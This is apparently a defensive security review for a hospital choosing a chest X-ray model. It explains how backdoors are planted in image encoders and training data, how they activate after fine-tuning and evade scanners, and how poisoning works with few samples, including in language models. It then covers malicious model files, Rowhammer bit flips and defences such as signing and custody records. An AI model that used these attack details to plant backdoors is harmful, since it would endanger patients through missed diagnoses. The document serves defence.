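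Across six combinations of small-image datasets, the attack succeeded on 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered images. Classifiers built on untampered encoders assigned 1.7% to 46.1% of the same images to the target class. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed within one percentage point of normal, but it rose by about ten points on photographs of house numbers. Jia and colleagues suspect that the tampering happened to improve the encoder's features for those messy photographs.

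Frozen encoders are common in medical research. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tests four of them on chest X-rays and trains only small components on top. If the hospital group used RAD-DINO with a single-layer classifier, it would be in the same position as the users in *BadEncoder*.

Low-rank adapters fall between freezing the base network and fully fine-tuning it. Users often multiply the adapter's correction BA by a scaling factor s, so the base weights W become W + sBA. In a single-layer classifier, suppose the backdoor's target class outscores the correct class by b on a triggered image before adaptation, and the unscaled adapter reduces this lead by c. The correct class then wins only if sc > b.

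Luong and Chen argue that adapters usually fail to remove backdoors because their corrections are too weak. In two families of language models, they found that the adapters' largest singular values were far smaller than those of the original weights in every layer. (A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input.) The adapters also overlapped only slightly with the main directions of the original weights, which may include directions the trigger uses. Luong and Chen did not test image encoders, but the reasoning applies to any network with such adapters. A hospital that uses an adapter to save money should not assume that it will remove a backdoor from the base network.

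### Poison-then-Hide: a backdoor that appears after full fine-tuning

Anyone with enough computing power can easily counter the attacks described so far by retraining every layer. Poison-then-Hide, which Jin and colleagues published in 2026, largely removes this defense. The attacker releases a base network in which the trigger has little or no effect, and the backdoor becomes active when the victim fine-tunes the whole network on clean images. In a test with satellite photographs, the trigger produced the target class 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards.

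The attacker controls the released network but not the victim's images or training. To prepare the network, the attacker must guess what kind of task the victim will use it for and what the target class will mean, and collect some similar images. Jin and colleagues suggest that a limited set of public chest X-rays might be enough for a pneumonia detector. The released file can still look like an ordinary ImageNet network, so the victim could be attacked without choosing an obviously medical one.

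Their medical test used Camelyon17, the lymph-node collection, with "no tumor" as the target class. The simulated victim fine-tuned on images from three hospitals, and the researchers tested the resulting model on images from a fourth. They ran a similar test with two collections of aerial photographs, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Base network | Clean accuracy, pathology | Flip rate, pathology | Clean accuracy, aerial | Flip rate, aerial |
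|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 94.2% | 17.3 points above the next-best attack | 92.3% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | 99.3% | 40.5% | 91.3% | 39.7% |

The backdoor was less reliable in CLIP and DINOv2 than in the older ResNet-50. But even in the DINOv2 model, which classified 99.3% of clean images correctly, the trigger turned about two in five tumour images from a correct answer into a false negative. The flip rates varied a good deal between runs, and the 95% interval for ResNet-50 on pathology was about 60% to 84%.

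Two older attacks also did well on pathology, with flip rates of 58% and 63% on ResNet-50, compared with 18% and 12% on the aerial photographs. Jin and colleagues suggest that a task with many classes is harder to attack. The aerial collections have 21 and 45 classes, while the pathology task has two. If that is right, the hospital group's model would also be easier to attack, because it too has only two classes.

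Jin and colleagues report no test of their trigger on an untampered network fine-tuned in the same way, a control that both *BadNets* and *BadEncoder* included. They tuned the trigger against simulated fine-tuned networks, so some of the flips may come from a pattern that would fool any such network, which would make them evasion rather than a backdoor. Another test suggests that the altered weights do matter. When the victim's training data included all 919 images that the attacker had tampered with, this time with correct labels, the flip rate fell from 99.6% to zero and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. A pattern that fooled every network would probably still have worked after that training.

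A hospital can't rely on this effect, because it would have to train on most of the attacker's images. When the overlap was 25% or 50%, the results varied widely between runs. Having more data than the attacker did not help either. In one test, the attacker had 3,000 images and the victim had about 200 times as many, and the attack still succeeded 55% of the time.

An adapter offered no protection in Jin and colleagues' one run with it. They adapted a ResNet-18 to read house numbers while training only 2.5% of the weights. The attack success rate was 55.0%, compared with 54.1% after full fine-tuning, and accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 97.4%. A single run on house numbers is weak evidence about adapters on radiographs, but the result is consistent with Luong and Chen's argument.

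For the attack to work, the attacker must guess the victim's task and also use images that look reasonably like the victim's. Jin and colleagues prepared a network for a victim who would fine-tune it to read digits in photographs of house numbers. After that fine-tuning, the flip rate was 45.2%, but it fell to 1.1% when they showed the same model handwritten digits. When the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the flip rate was 0.04%, with 99.4% accuracy on clean images. The ten classes were the same throughout, so the attacker had guessed the right task in every case.

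An attacker is unusually likely to meet that condition with chest radiographs, because they are so standardized and large public collections exist. Differences between hospitals did not stop the attack on Camelyon17, where the test images tended to be darker than the training images. The hospital group should probably assume that the attack could work on its images, although nobody appears to have tested Poison-then-Hide on radiographs.

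The attacker still has to add the trigger to the patient's image. The trigger changes pixels across the whole image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. An object in the X-ray room could hardly reproduce that, so the attacker would need to edit the image file. Jin and colleagues also found that most general-purpose backdoor scanners missed this backdoor, but a specialised one caught it in every CLIP model they tested.

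### BadBone: a backdoor that waits for a prompt

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to visual prompt learning, in which the user leaves the base network frozen and trains a border of pixel values that goes around every image. The prompts described earlier also left the base network frozen, but they went in front of class names. In visual prompt learning, the user also assigns some of the network's existing classes to the new task, so output number 1 might mean "automobile", for instance.

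The attacker supplies the base network and has images similar to the user's, but does not control how the user trains the prompt. The trigger is a small white square. Without a prompt, a tampered network gave the target class on 0.10% of triggered ImageNet images, the same as an untampered one and what one would expect with a thousand classes if the trigger had no effect. Once the user had trained a prompt, the success rates on ResNet-50 were 98.7% for everyday objects, 99.2% for house numbers and 96.9% for satellite images. An untampered network with its own prompt gave the target class on 10.7% to 23.0% of the same images, so the altered weights caused most of the effect.

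Yang and colleagues say that the tampered networks remain useful, but on ImageNet the tampered ResNet-50 scored about 72%, compared with 76.2% for the original. A user who knew the original's accuracy could notice this drop if the attacker had republished someone else's network. If the attacker had trained the network and been the first to publish it, the user would have no accuracy figure from an untampered version to compare.

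With a prompt, the tampered network classified 91.0% of everyday objects correctly on the user's own task, against 51.6% for the untampered one. The attacker had already taught the tampered network this task while planting the backdoor. A team that tried several base networks and picked the most accurate would probably have chosen the tampered one.

The advantage shrinks when the attacker's images differ from the user's. When the attacker used a different collection of everyday objects in place of the user's images, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, but accuracy was only 54.2%, no better than an untampered network's. With photographs of faces, the attack succeeded 79.3% of the time and accuracy fell to 11.5%, which any user would notice. The attack may also work less well if the user doesn't assign the classes as the publisher recommends.

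All of these tests used small everyday, digit or satellite images, not medical ones. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems, and that a scan of the downloaded file checks the model only before the backdoor becomes active. Tests on the adapted model are therefore more relevant than tests on the download, although most of the scanners Yang and colleagues tried missed the backdoor there too.

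### What to look for in a base network

Most teams choose a base network by its accuracy. *CRS-Bench* (2026), which compares 15 encoder families on skin, eye and chest images, describes current practice as dominated by performance on clean test images. It adds measures such as calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). These measures should help a team choose a better encoder, but none would expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test images. After BadBone, a surprisingly high score for an encoder from an unfamiliar publisher is arguably a reason to inspect it more closely.

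**Publisher.** The most useful single check is whether the file comes from the account of the organisation that trained the network. This rules out the third-party attacker in *BadEncoder*, who needs only a clean encoder to tamper with and somewhere to republish it. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) lists the download addresses of its encoders. RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP come from Microsoft's account, and DINOv2 from Facebook's. Some of the skin and eye encoders come from accounts called chanwkim, redlessone and iszt. Those files may be sound, and small academic groups do much of the work in this field, but a hospital would need to find out who runs the accounts and who would be responsible for a problem.

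A well-known publisher has a reputation to lose and probably has better security, but a dishonest employee or an intruder could still tamper with the model. The account name also doesn't show that the file is the one the organisation made. Cryptographic signatures are used to check that.

**Documented training.** RAD-DINO's makers publish a list of the images they used to train it. With such a list, the hospital group can look into where the images came from and check whether any of its test images were among them, which would inflate the model's test results. If the training code is also public, someone else could in principle repeat the training. But a list does not prove that the published weights came only from those images. In both *BadEncoder* and Poison-then-Hide, the attacker can start from an honestly trained network and alter it afterwards, so the original documentation would still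 look correct.

**Number of independent users.** Users of a popular network have probably found its ordinary faults. They can also compare copies, which makes it harder for an attacker to swap the file unnoticed. Popularity is much weaker evidence against a dormant backdoor, because users who have never put the trigger on an image have not tested for it, and users with different tasks may never activate it. A popular network is also a more attractive target. The number of downloads should therefore count for less than the number of teams that have published detailed tests on similar images.

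**Medical or general pretraining.** General networks have a small advantage over medical ones because an attacker has to guess which of thousands of possible tasks they will be used for, and the handwritten-digit result shows that a poor guess can make the attack fail. The likely use of a chest X-ray encoder is much easier to guess. But general pretraining offers little protection against an attacker who is targeting chest radiography, since the tampered networks in the Camelyon17 tests began as general ones.

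The general-purpose SigLIP2 was also clearly worse than Ark+ at detecting pneumothorax in Li and colleagues' comparison, even after full fine-tuning. Choosing SigLIP2 would mean accepting more missed pneumothoraces every year to reduce a risk that nobody can estimate, which looks like a bad trade for the hospital group.

Training a base network from scratch removes the publisher from the threat model, but it is rarely practical for a hospital. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, while the hospital group has 20,000 radiographs. The group could add public medical images, but then it would have to trust whoever assembled and labelled them. Either way, it would still depend on other people's training software.

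*Cracks in Embeddings* shows a modest version of this option. The original weights of one chest X-ray encoder, X-WIN, were not public, so the researchers trained their own with a smaller collection of CT scans. They knew the history of the resulting network, but it was not the one the original paper had tested, so a hospital that did the same would have to validate its network from scratch. An attacker has much less work to do. Jin and colleagues report that each full run of their experiment, including the victim's fine-tuning, took between 30 minutes and 6 hours on one graphics card.

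For the hospital group, the best choice is probably a well-documented chest X-ray encoder downloaded from its maker's own account, with every layer fine-tuned. If the encoder behaves like Ark+, full fine-tuning will take more computing time without reducing accuracy, and it should defeat a backdoor that depends on frozen layers. It would not reliably stop Poison-then-Hide. Protection against that attack depends mainly on the publisher's honesty and security, and on keeping attackers away from the systems that carry the group's images.

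## Proving where the weight files came from and that they are unchanged

The hospital group chose its base network partly because it trusts the publisher, so it needs to know that the file on its disk is the one the publisher released and that nobody swaps it on the way to the inference server. The procedure is to download the file from the publisher's own account, check its hash and signature, load it in a format that cannot run code, record it in an inventory, and repeat the checks whenever the file changes hands. These are ordinary software-security methods, and most take little effort. They can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher released it.

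### Comparing the hash

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The most common kind, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one. Trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

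A base network the size of RAD-DINO, stored at four bytes per weight, takes up about 346 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can hash it in a second or two. If the result matches the hash the publisher lists, the group has the same file the publisher hashed. But an intruder who takes over the publisher's account can replace both the file and the listed hash, so the group should also get the hash from a second place, such as the maker's own website.

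The group must also load the same copy that it hashed. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for AI models. The library checked a repository for unapproved code and then fetched the files in a separate request, so an attacker could get code past the check by changing the repository in between. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026. The group can avoid this problem by downloading the files once, hashing the local copy and loading that copy.

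### Verifying the signature

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. RSA, one of the older schemes, is easy to follow with small numbers. Let the public key be n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key d = 7, and suppose the file's hash is 4. The signer calculates

s = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, because 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If somebody swaps in a file whose hash is 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. To sign the new file, the attacker would need d. That is easy to work out from 33, but not from the numbers hundreds of digits long that real keys use.

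A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing them together, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in June 2025. The signer lists every file with its hash and signs the list, so replacing either the weights or a configuration file invalidates the signature. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

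Signers can use their organisation's certificates, a plain key pair, or Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to guard a long-term private key. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, and the service issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that, to verify the model, the user has to specify the expected identity and the login provider that confirms it. These details matter because an attacker can sign a tampered model from their own account, and the signature will be valid for that account. The hospital group should decide in advance whose signature it will accept, rather than copy the name from the download page.

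Adoption of model signing is uneven. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes adding signing to Kaggle, Google's model hub. The signing tool was still labelled alpha in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October. A chest X-ray encoder from a small university team may well come without a signature. The hospital group can then sign the file when it arrives, which protects against later swaps but not earlier ones.

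A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key or account approved exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the model is free of backdoors, because an attacker may have signed it with a stolen key, or an honest developer may have signed it without knowing that someone planted a backdoor during training.

### Loading the file without running code

Many researchers share weights in pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. Loading a pickle file runs a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands. Hugging Face designed safetensors as a safer replacement. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a file in this format has a short text header followed by raw numbers, with nothing to execute. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026)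 announced the format's transfer to that neutral organization in April.

Pickle is still common, even among reputable publishers. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them in March 2025. About a fifth offered only pickle files, including more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

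If the hospital group can only get a pickle file, it should use the restricted loader in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The loader blocks calls to functions outside a short approved list, and recent versions of PyTorch use it by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 held at least one file that the loader would reject. The group could open such a file on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and wipe the machine. Scanning for known dangerous functions is a weaker protection. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious files that got past two leading scanners.

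Malicious files on public hubs are well documented. Goodin (2024), in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, reports that the security firm JFrog found roughly 100 submissions that performed hidden actions when a user loaded them. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports at least two more in early 2025 that evaded detection. By April 2025, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* had counted 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, but most of these probably don't involve an attack, because the company flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose.

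In several attacks from 2026, the malicious code was outside the weights:

- **May:** HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI model. Its instructions told users to run a script, which installed a password stealer. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but the attackers had almost certainly inflated the number. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked machine-generated.
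- **24 November:** Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories after a report from JFrog, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A configuration file pointed to code that stole credentials. The code ran before the software read any weights, but only if the user had allowed the repository to run its own code. JFrog found no real victims.
- **26 November:** Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub and found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads. Two of them carried a Windows trojan after the last of the weights, where loading software does not look. The safetensors loader refuses a file with leftover bytes like these.

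Safetensors alone is therefore not enough. The hospital group should also leave a repository's own code disabled in the settings, and read any accompanying script before running it. Hashes and signatures would have done little to protect the victims in these cases, because the attackers had published the files themselves. Checking the account name against the real publisher's would have exposed the OpenAI imitation.

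These attackers seem to have wanted passwords or control of computers, and none of the reports describes a model altered to give wrong diagnoses. But an intruder who gets into a developer's machine this way could then replace the weights stored there.

### Recording how the model was made

Build provenance is a statement of how a file was produced. It lists the system that did the work, the code and inputs it used, and the hash of the result. The main framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which comes from general software and has three build levels. Level 1 requires only that the statement exist. At level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service must also isolate users' jobs from the signing key and from each other.

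For the hospital group's model, a level 3 statement would be good evidence that a particular service ran this training code on this base network and these 20,000 radiographs, but it would not show whether somebody had poisoned the radiographs.

A bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, such as its base network, datasets and software libraries. Regulators already ask for one with some medical device software. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for AI models and datasets. An inventory is most useful after someone discovers a problem with a component. For example, if a publisher announces that an intruder tampered with its base network, the group can search for every model it built from that network.

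However, an inventory can contain false claims. Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual proposal, not a standard. A team can partly fix this by including each file's hash and signing the inventory. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion in Sigstore's code repository, ralphbean notes that signatures, provenance statements and bills of materials can all use one signed format, which would let a hospital store and check them together.

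### When the file has to change

Even a legitimate change to a weight file produces a new file that the publisher never signed and that doesn't match the publisher's hash. Converting a pickle file to safetensors changes the bytes but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, as does compression, such as rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits to save memory.

After a conversion, a second person can open both files and confirm that every weight is identical. Rounding is a fixed calculation, so that person can repeat it and should get the same numbers. Fine-tuning is harder to check this way because graphics processors often add numbers in a slightly different order each time. The tiny differences build up, so two training runs rarely produce identical files, even when nobody has tampered with them.

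*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate the bot that converted Hugging Face models to safetensors. An attacker could have replaced users' models by impersonating the bot.

A signed record of each step can reconnect the final file to the original. The record for step k contains:

record k = (hash of input file, hash of output file, code, data, settings, date, hash of record k − 1)

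The person responsible for each step signs its record. The chain is unbroken if the input hash at every step equals the output hash of the step before. Altering an old record would change its hash, which would no longer match the hash stored in the next record. Sharif proposes a similar chain from the training data to each answer the model gives.

The record is still only a claim by the person who signed it. That person could list the approved base network as the input but train a different one.

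### Weights that change in memory

Weights can pass every check on disk and still change after the server loads them into memory. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. When a program reads one row of cells very rapidly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect known as Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics card common in workstations. They flipped eight bits in the four memory banks they tested.

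Flipping one bit in one weight cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.3% to under 0.1%. A 16-bit weight has a five-bit exponent that sets its size as a power of two, and the exponent's top bit is worth 16. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The attacker needed to run a program on the same GPU as the model, with the GPU's error correction off. The same method produced no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

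The hospital group would notice a collapse like that almost at once, but might miss a backdoor. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, found that flipping a single well-chosen bit could plant a backdoor in an image classifier. On average, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time and accuracy fell by 0.06%.

An attacker with only eight bits to choose from would have trouble flipping the right one, but that limit has since weakened. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 attack.

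The usual remedy is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the card can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. It stopped the earlier attacks, but GPUThor can flip several bits in the same block. With ECC on, the researchers could crash an A6000 about once an hour and take control of the host computer. Among the cards they tested, they found no flips on those with HBM, a type of memory common in data centres, or on newer ones with GDDR6, the type in the A6000.

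OSG (2026), a US research-computing consortium, summarises NVIDIA's current advice as keeping ECC on, restricting the card's access to the host's memory, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares the card. For the hospital group, the simplest protection is to run the model on a card that nobody else uses.

Attackers can target code in memory as well as weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered a single branch instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while it was in the graphics card's memory. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, although every weight was still correct.

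Runtime attestation lets another computer check what the server has loaded. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip folds each hash into a running value m:

new m = hash(old m, hash of the next component)

A security chip in the server holds a value, m, that software can add to but can't set directly, so the final m depends on every component and their order. The program that loads the model can add the hash of the weight file to m. The checking computer then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with m. A correct reply shows that the server loaded the expected software and weights, as long as the chip and the first program to run are sound. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply.

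Attestation covers only what the server loaded, so a bit that flips an hour later doesn't change m. The group can narrow this gap by periodically copying the weights back from the card and hashing them. It can also run the model on a few radiographs with known scores, which would reveal a collapse like the one in GPUBreach but probably not a backdoor. Ideally, the server would sign each result along with the model version that produced it, but according to Sharif, no production system does this yet.

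### A custody record with five entries

Suppose the hospital group downloads its base network as a signed pickle file, converts it, fine-tunes it and rounds the resulting weights to 16 bits for the server. The custody record below has one entry for each hand-over, and each person signs with their own key. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Signed by | Hash received | Hash produced | Check before signing |
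|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download | Security officer | 3f9a | 3f9a | Publisher's signature and listed hash |
| 2. Conversion to safetensors | Data engineer | 3f9a | b172 | A colleague compares every weight |
| 3. Fine-tuning on 20,000 radiographs | Machine-learning lead | b172 | 64d0 | Image files match their listed hashes |
| 4. Rounding, then testing on 2,000 radiographs | Test lead | 64d0 | e85c | A colleague repeats the rounding; sensitivity is about 90% |
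| 5. Installation on the server | Systems administrator | e85c | e85c | Attestation includes e85c |

Nobody starts work on a file until its hash matches the one produced in the previous entry.

An intruder gets into the shared drive after fine-tuning and replaces the model with a backdoored copy. The copy has the same name and size and, like the original, finds 90 of the 100 pneumothoraces in the test set, so it would pass ordinary testing. But when the test lead hashes the file at entry 4, the result is 9c41 instead of the 64d0 recorded in entry 3, and the work stops. The intruder could change entry 3 to 9c41, but couldn't sign the edited entry without the machine-learning lead's private key.

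At entry 1, the group would catch a file swapped at the publisher's account, unless the intruder also had the publisher's signing key. At entry 3, it would catch a swap of the converted file. If someone replaced the file on the server after installation, attestation would show the wrong hash the next time the server loaded the model.

The record would not reveal a swap made by the person who signs the entry. If the machine-learning lead, or a contractor doing the same job, replaced the model with a backdoored one before signing entry 3, the record would list the backdoored file's hash as the correct one, and entries 4 and 5 would pass. A backdoor already in the publisher's signed file would pass all five entries. If the group later suspected either problem, the record would at least show who had handled the model at each step, and the group could compare the files from each step if it had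 kept copies.

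## Fine-tuning safely: poisoned training images, labels and shared prompts

Entry 3 of the hospital group's custody record shows that nobody changed the 20,000 training radiographs after the group listed their hashes, but it can't show that the images and labels were sound at that point. To plant a backdoor through the data, an attacker adds a trigger to some radiographs that show a pneumothorax and relabels them "no pneumothorax". The group then trains the backdoor into its own model, using its own code and server.

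### Radiographs, skin lesions and kidney scans

An early test on medical images used a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs labelled for 14 diseases. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) added a trigger, a black square of at most 4 by 4 pixels, to 40% of the training images. They relabelled those images as showing only one chosen disease, so that the trigger would make the model report that disease and miss any others. With a 3-by-3 square, the model reported the chosen disease, with at least 60% confidence, on 99.9% of triggered images that did not show it. Its AUROC on clean images was 0.851, about the same as the 0.846 of a model trained on clean data.

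These are the best figures from any epoch (one pass through the training images), which makes the attack look more effective. By the same measure, the model trained on clean data had a "success rate" of 57%. The evidence for the 3-by-3 trigger is still strong, because it averaged 99.4% even in its worst epoch. The single-pixel trigger reached 100%, but the evidence for it is weaker, because in at least one epoch the model recognised the true diseases about as well on triggered images as on clean ones.

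In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of a collection of 25,331 skin photographs. Their trigger faintly changed the coarse pattern of light and dark across the whole image, using the pattern from an unrelated photograph. The model assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class 99.5% of the time, and its accuracy on clean images was 85.4%, against 86.2% without poisoning. A plain white patch worked just as well (99.9% and 86.1%), so the subtler trigger's only advantage was concealment.

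The choice of trigger made more difference when the model had to outline a tumour. On kidney CT scans, with 30% of the training data poisoned, the faint trigger made the model label 71% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney, compared with 59% for the patch. On endoscopy video, where the model draws boxes around image artefacts, the attack mostly failed, changing only 16.6% of the boxes to the attacker's class even with 20% of the data poisoned.

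Nwadike and colleagues suggested that radiologists could spot a trigger with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. In their example, the colours moved towards the black square. But with Feng and colleagues' trigger, which covers the whole image, the heat maps looked much like those of a clean model.

### Poisoned prompts and how they spread

The attackers in those experiments had to get altered images into somebody else's training set. Anyone who supplies a prompt avoids that problem because they train it themselves. In *BAPLe* (2024), the attack that Khan and colleagues later extended, the researchers trained a prompt for PLIP, a model for microscope slides, on 288 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Eight of the images (2.8%, though the researchers report 5%) carried a trigger and a false label. For one target class, the attack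 worked on 99.9% of triggered images, and the prompt was as accurate on clean images as an untampered one.

The figure of eight poisoned images is less alarming than it sounds, because this attacker also tunes the trigger to the model and could use any number of poisoned images without the hospital seeing them. We can't use this figure to estimate how many an insider would have to slip into a hospital's own data.

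Khan and colleagues repeated the attack on 12 combinations of model and dataset, using each class in turn as the target. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in 11 of them. The table shows five.

| Model and images | Accuracy with a clean prompt | Accuracy with a poisoned prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 radiographs | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP, mixed chest radiographs (MIMIC) | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
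| BioMedCLIP, pneumonia radiographs | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| PLIP, colorectal tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

Accuracy on the MIMIC radiographs fell by 11 percentage points, which a hospital would notice if it had trained a clean prompt for comparison. In most of the other cases, accuracy changed little.

The trigger combined faint noise across the image with a small patch in one corner. In the colorectal test, the noise alone worked 93.7% of the time and the patch alone 82.8%. Adding the noise requires editing the image file, but a patch might be mistaken for an ordinary marker or logo.

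A prompt trained for one model can also carry its backdoor to another. Khan and colleagues moved both the prompt and the trigger without adjusting either. The attack's success rate fell by less than 10 percentage points from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, but it fell considerably in the other direction. The result depended more on the dataset than on the direction between PLIP and QuiltNet. The attack transferred worst on colorectal tissue and best on digestive tissue, where its success rate barely fell. Accuracy on clean digestive tissue images dropped substantially, however, so some of the apparent success may be ordinary error.

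Hospitals can easily avoid these problems by training their own prompts instead of downloading them. Khan and colleagues trained theirs on 32 images per class with a single graphics card, and most hospitals that can run such a model could do the same. DePLe, their method for repairing a suspect prompt, also needs a small set of clean labelled images.

### How many poisoned images are enough?

Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, however large its training set. If they are right, a hospital can't protect itself by collecting more clean images. But the claim comes largely from research on language models.

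For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They included poisoned documents in the training text to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers increased the number of clean examples in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed.

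That is strong evidence for language models, but the number of poisoned examples needed was constant only while other conditions stayed the same. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean training eventually removed almost all of the backdoor. The attacker also needed more poisoned examples when training steps were smaller, and small steps are common in fine-tuning medical encoders.

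Abtahi and colleagues, again citing the later version of *BadNets*, write that backdooring an image network takes about 200 to 400 poisoned samples, whether it is trained on 10,000 images or a million. Their explanation is that 250 poisoned samples expose the network to the backdoor 750 to 1,250 times over three to five passes through the data, whatever else the dataset contains. This seems incomplete, because it assumes that the clean images, which change the same weights between those exposures, never undo any of the attacker's work.

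The closest medical evidence on how many poisoned images an attack needs is in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*. One of its tests used PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of 4,708 training radiographs shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Poisoning 1% of them, about 47 images, made the network classify pneumonia as "normal" 98.9% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 2.9% for an untampered network. So an attack can succeed with well under 100 poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 everyday photographs, 1% meant 500 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 91.7% of the time.

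These results don't show whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the training set matters. The two datasets differ in their pictures and number of classes as well as their size, and a 3-by-3 square is conspicuous in an image 28 pixels wide. The *BAPLe* experiments are weak evidence that the number matters. With the nominal share fixed at 5%, the attack's success rate rose from 53.5% with four training images per class to 99.9% with 32. But the attacker was also training a better prompt, which could also explain the rise. A proper test would fix the number of poisoned radiographs and vary the number of clean ones from a few thousand to several hundred thousand. Nobody appears to have published one.

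Perhaps 50 altered images would be enough if the attack depends on their number, while 1% of the hospital group's 20,000 training images would be 200 if it depends on their share. The difference matters little here, because one person with access to the labels could alter either number in a few days. The rarity of the disease is a bigger obstacle. If 5% of the training images show a pneumothorax, as in the test set, there are only 1,000 to relabel. Someone might notice if relabelling 200 of them cut the share of positives from 5% to 4%, but nobody would notice the drop to 4.75% from relabelling 50.

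### When clean images make the poison stronger

A hospital that mixes a doubtful batch of images into a larger clean set to dilute any poison may strengthen it instead, as sometimes happened in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

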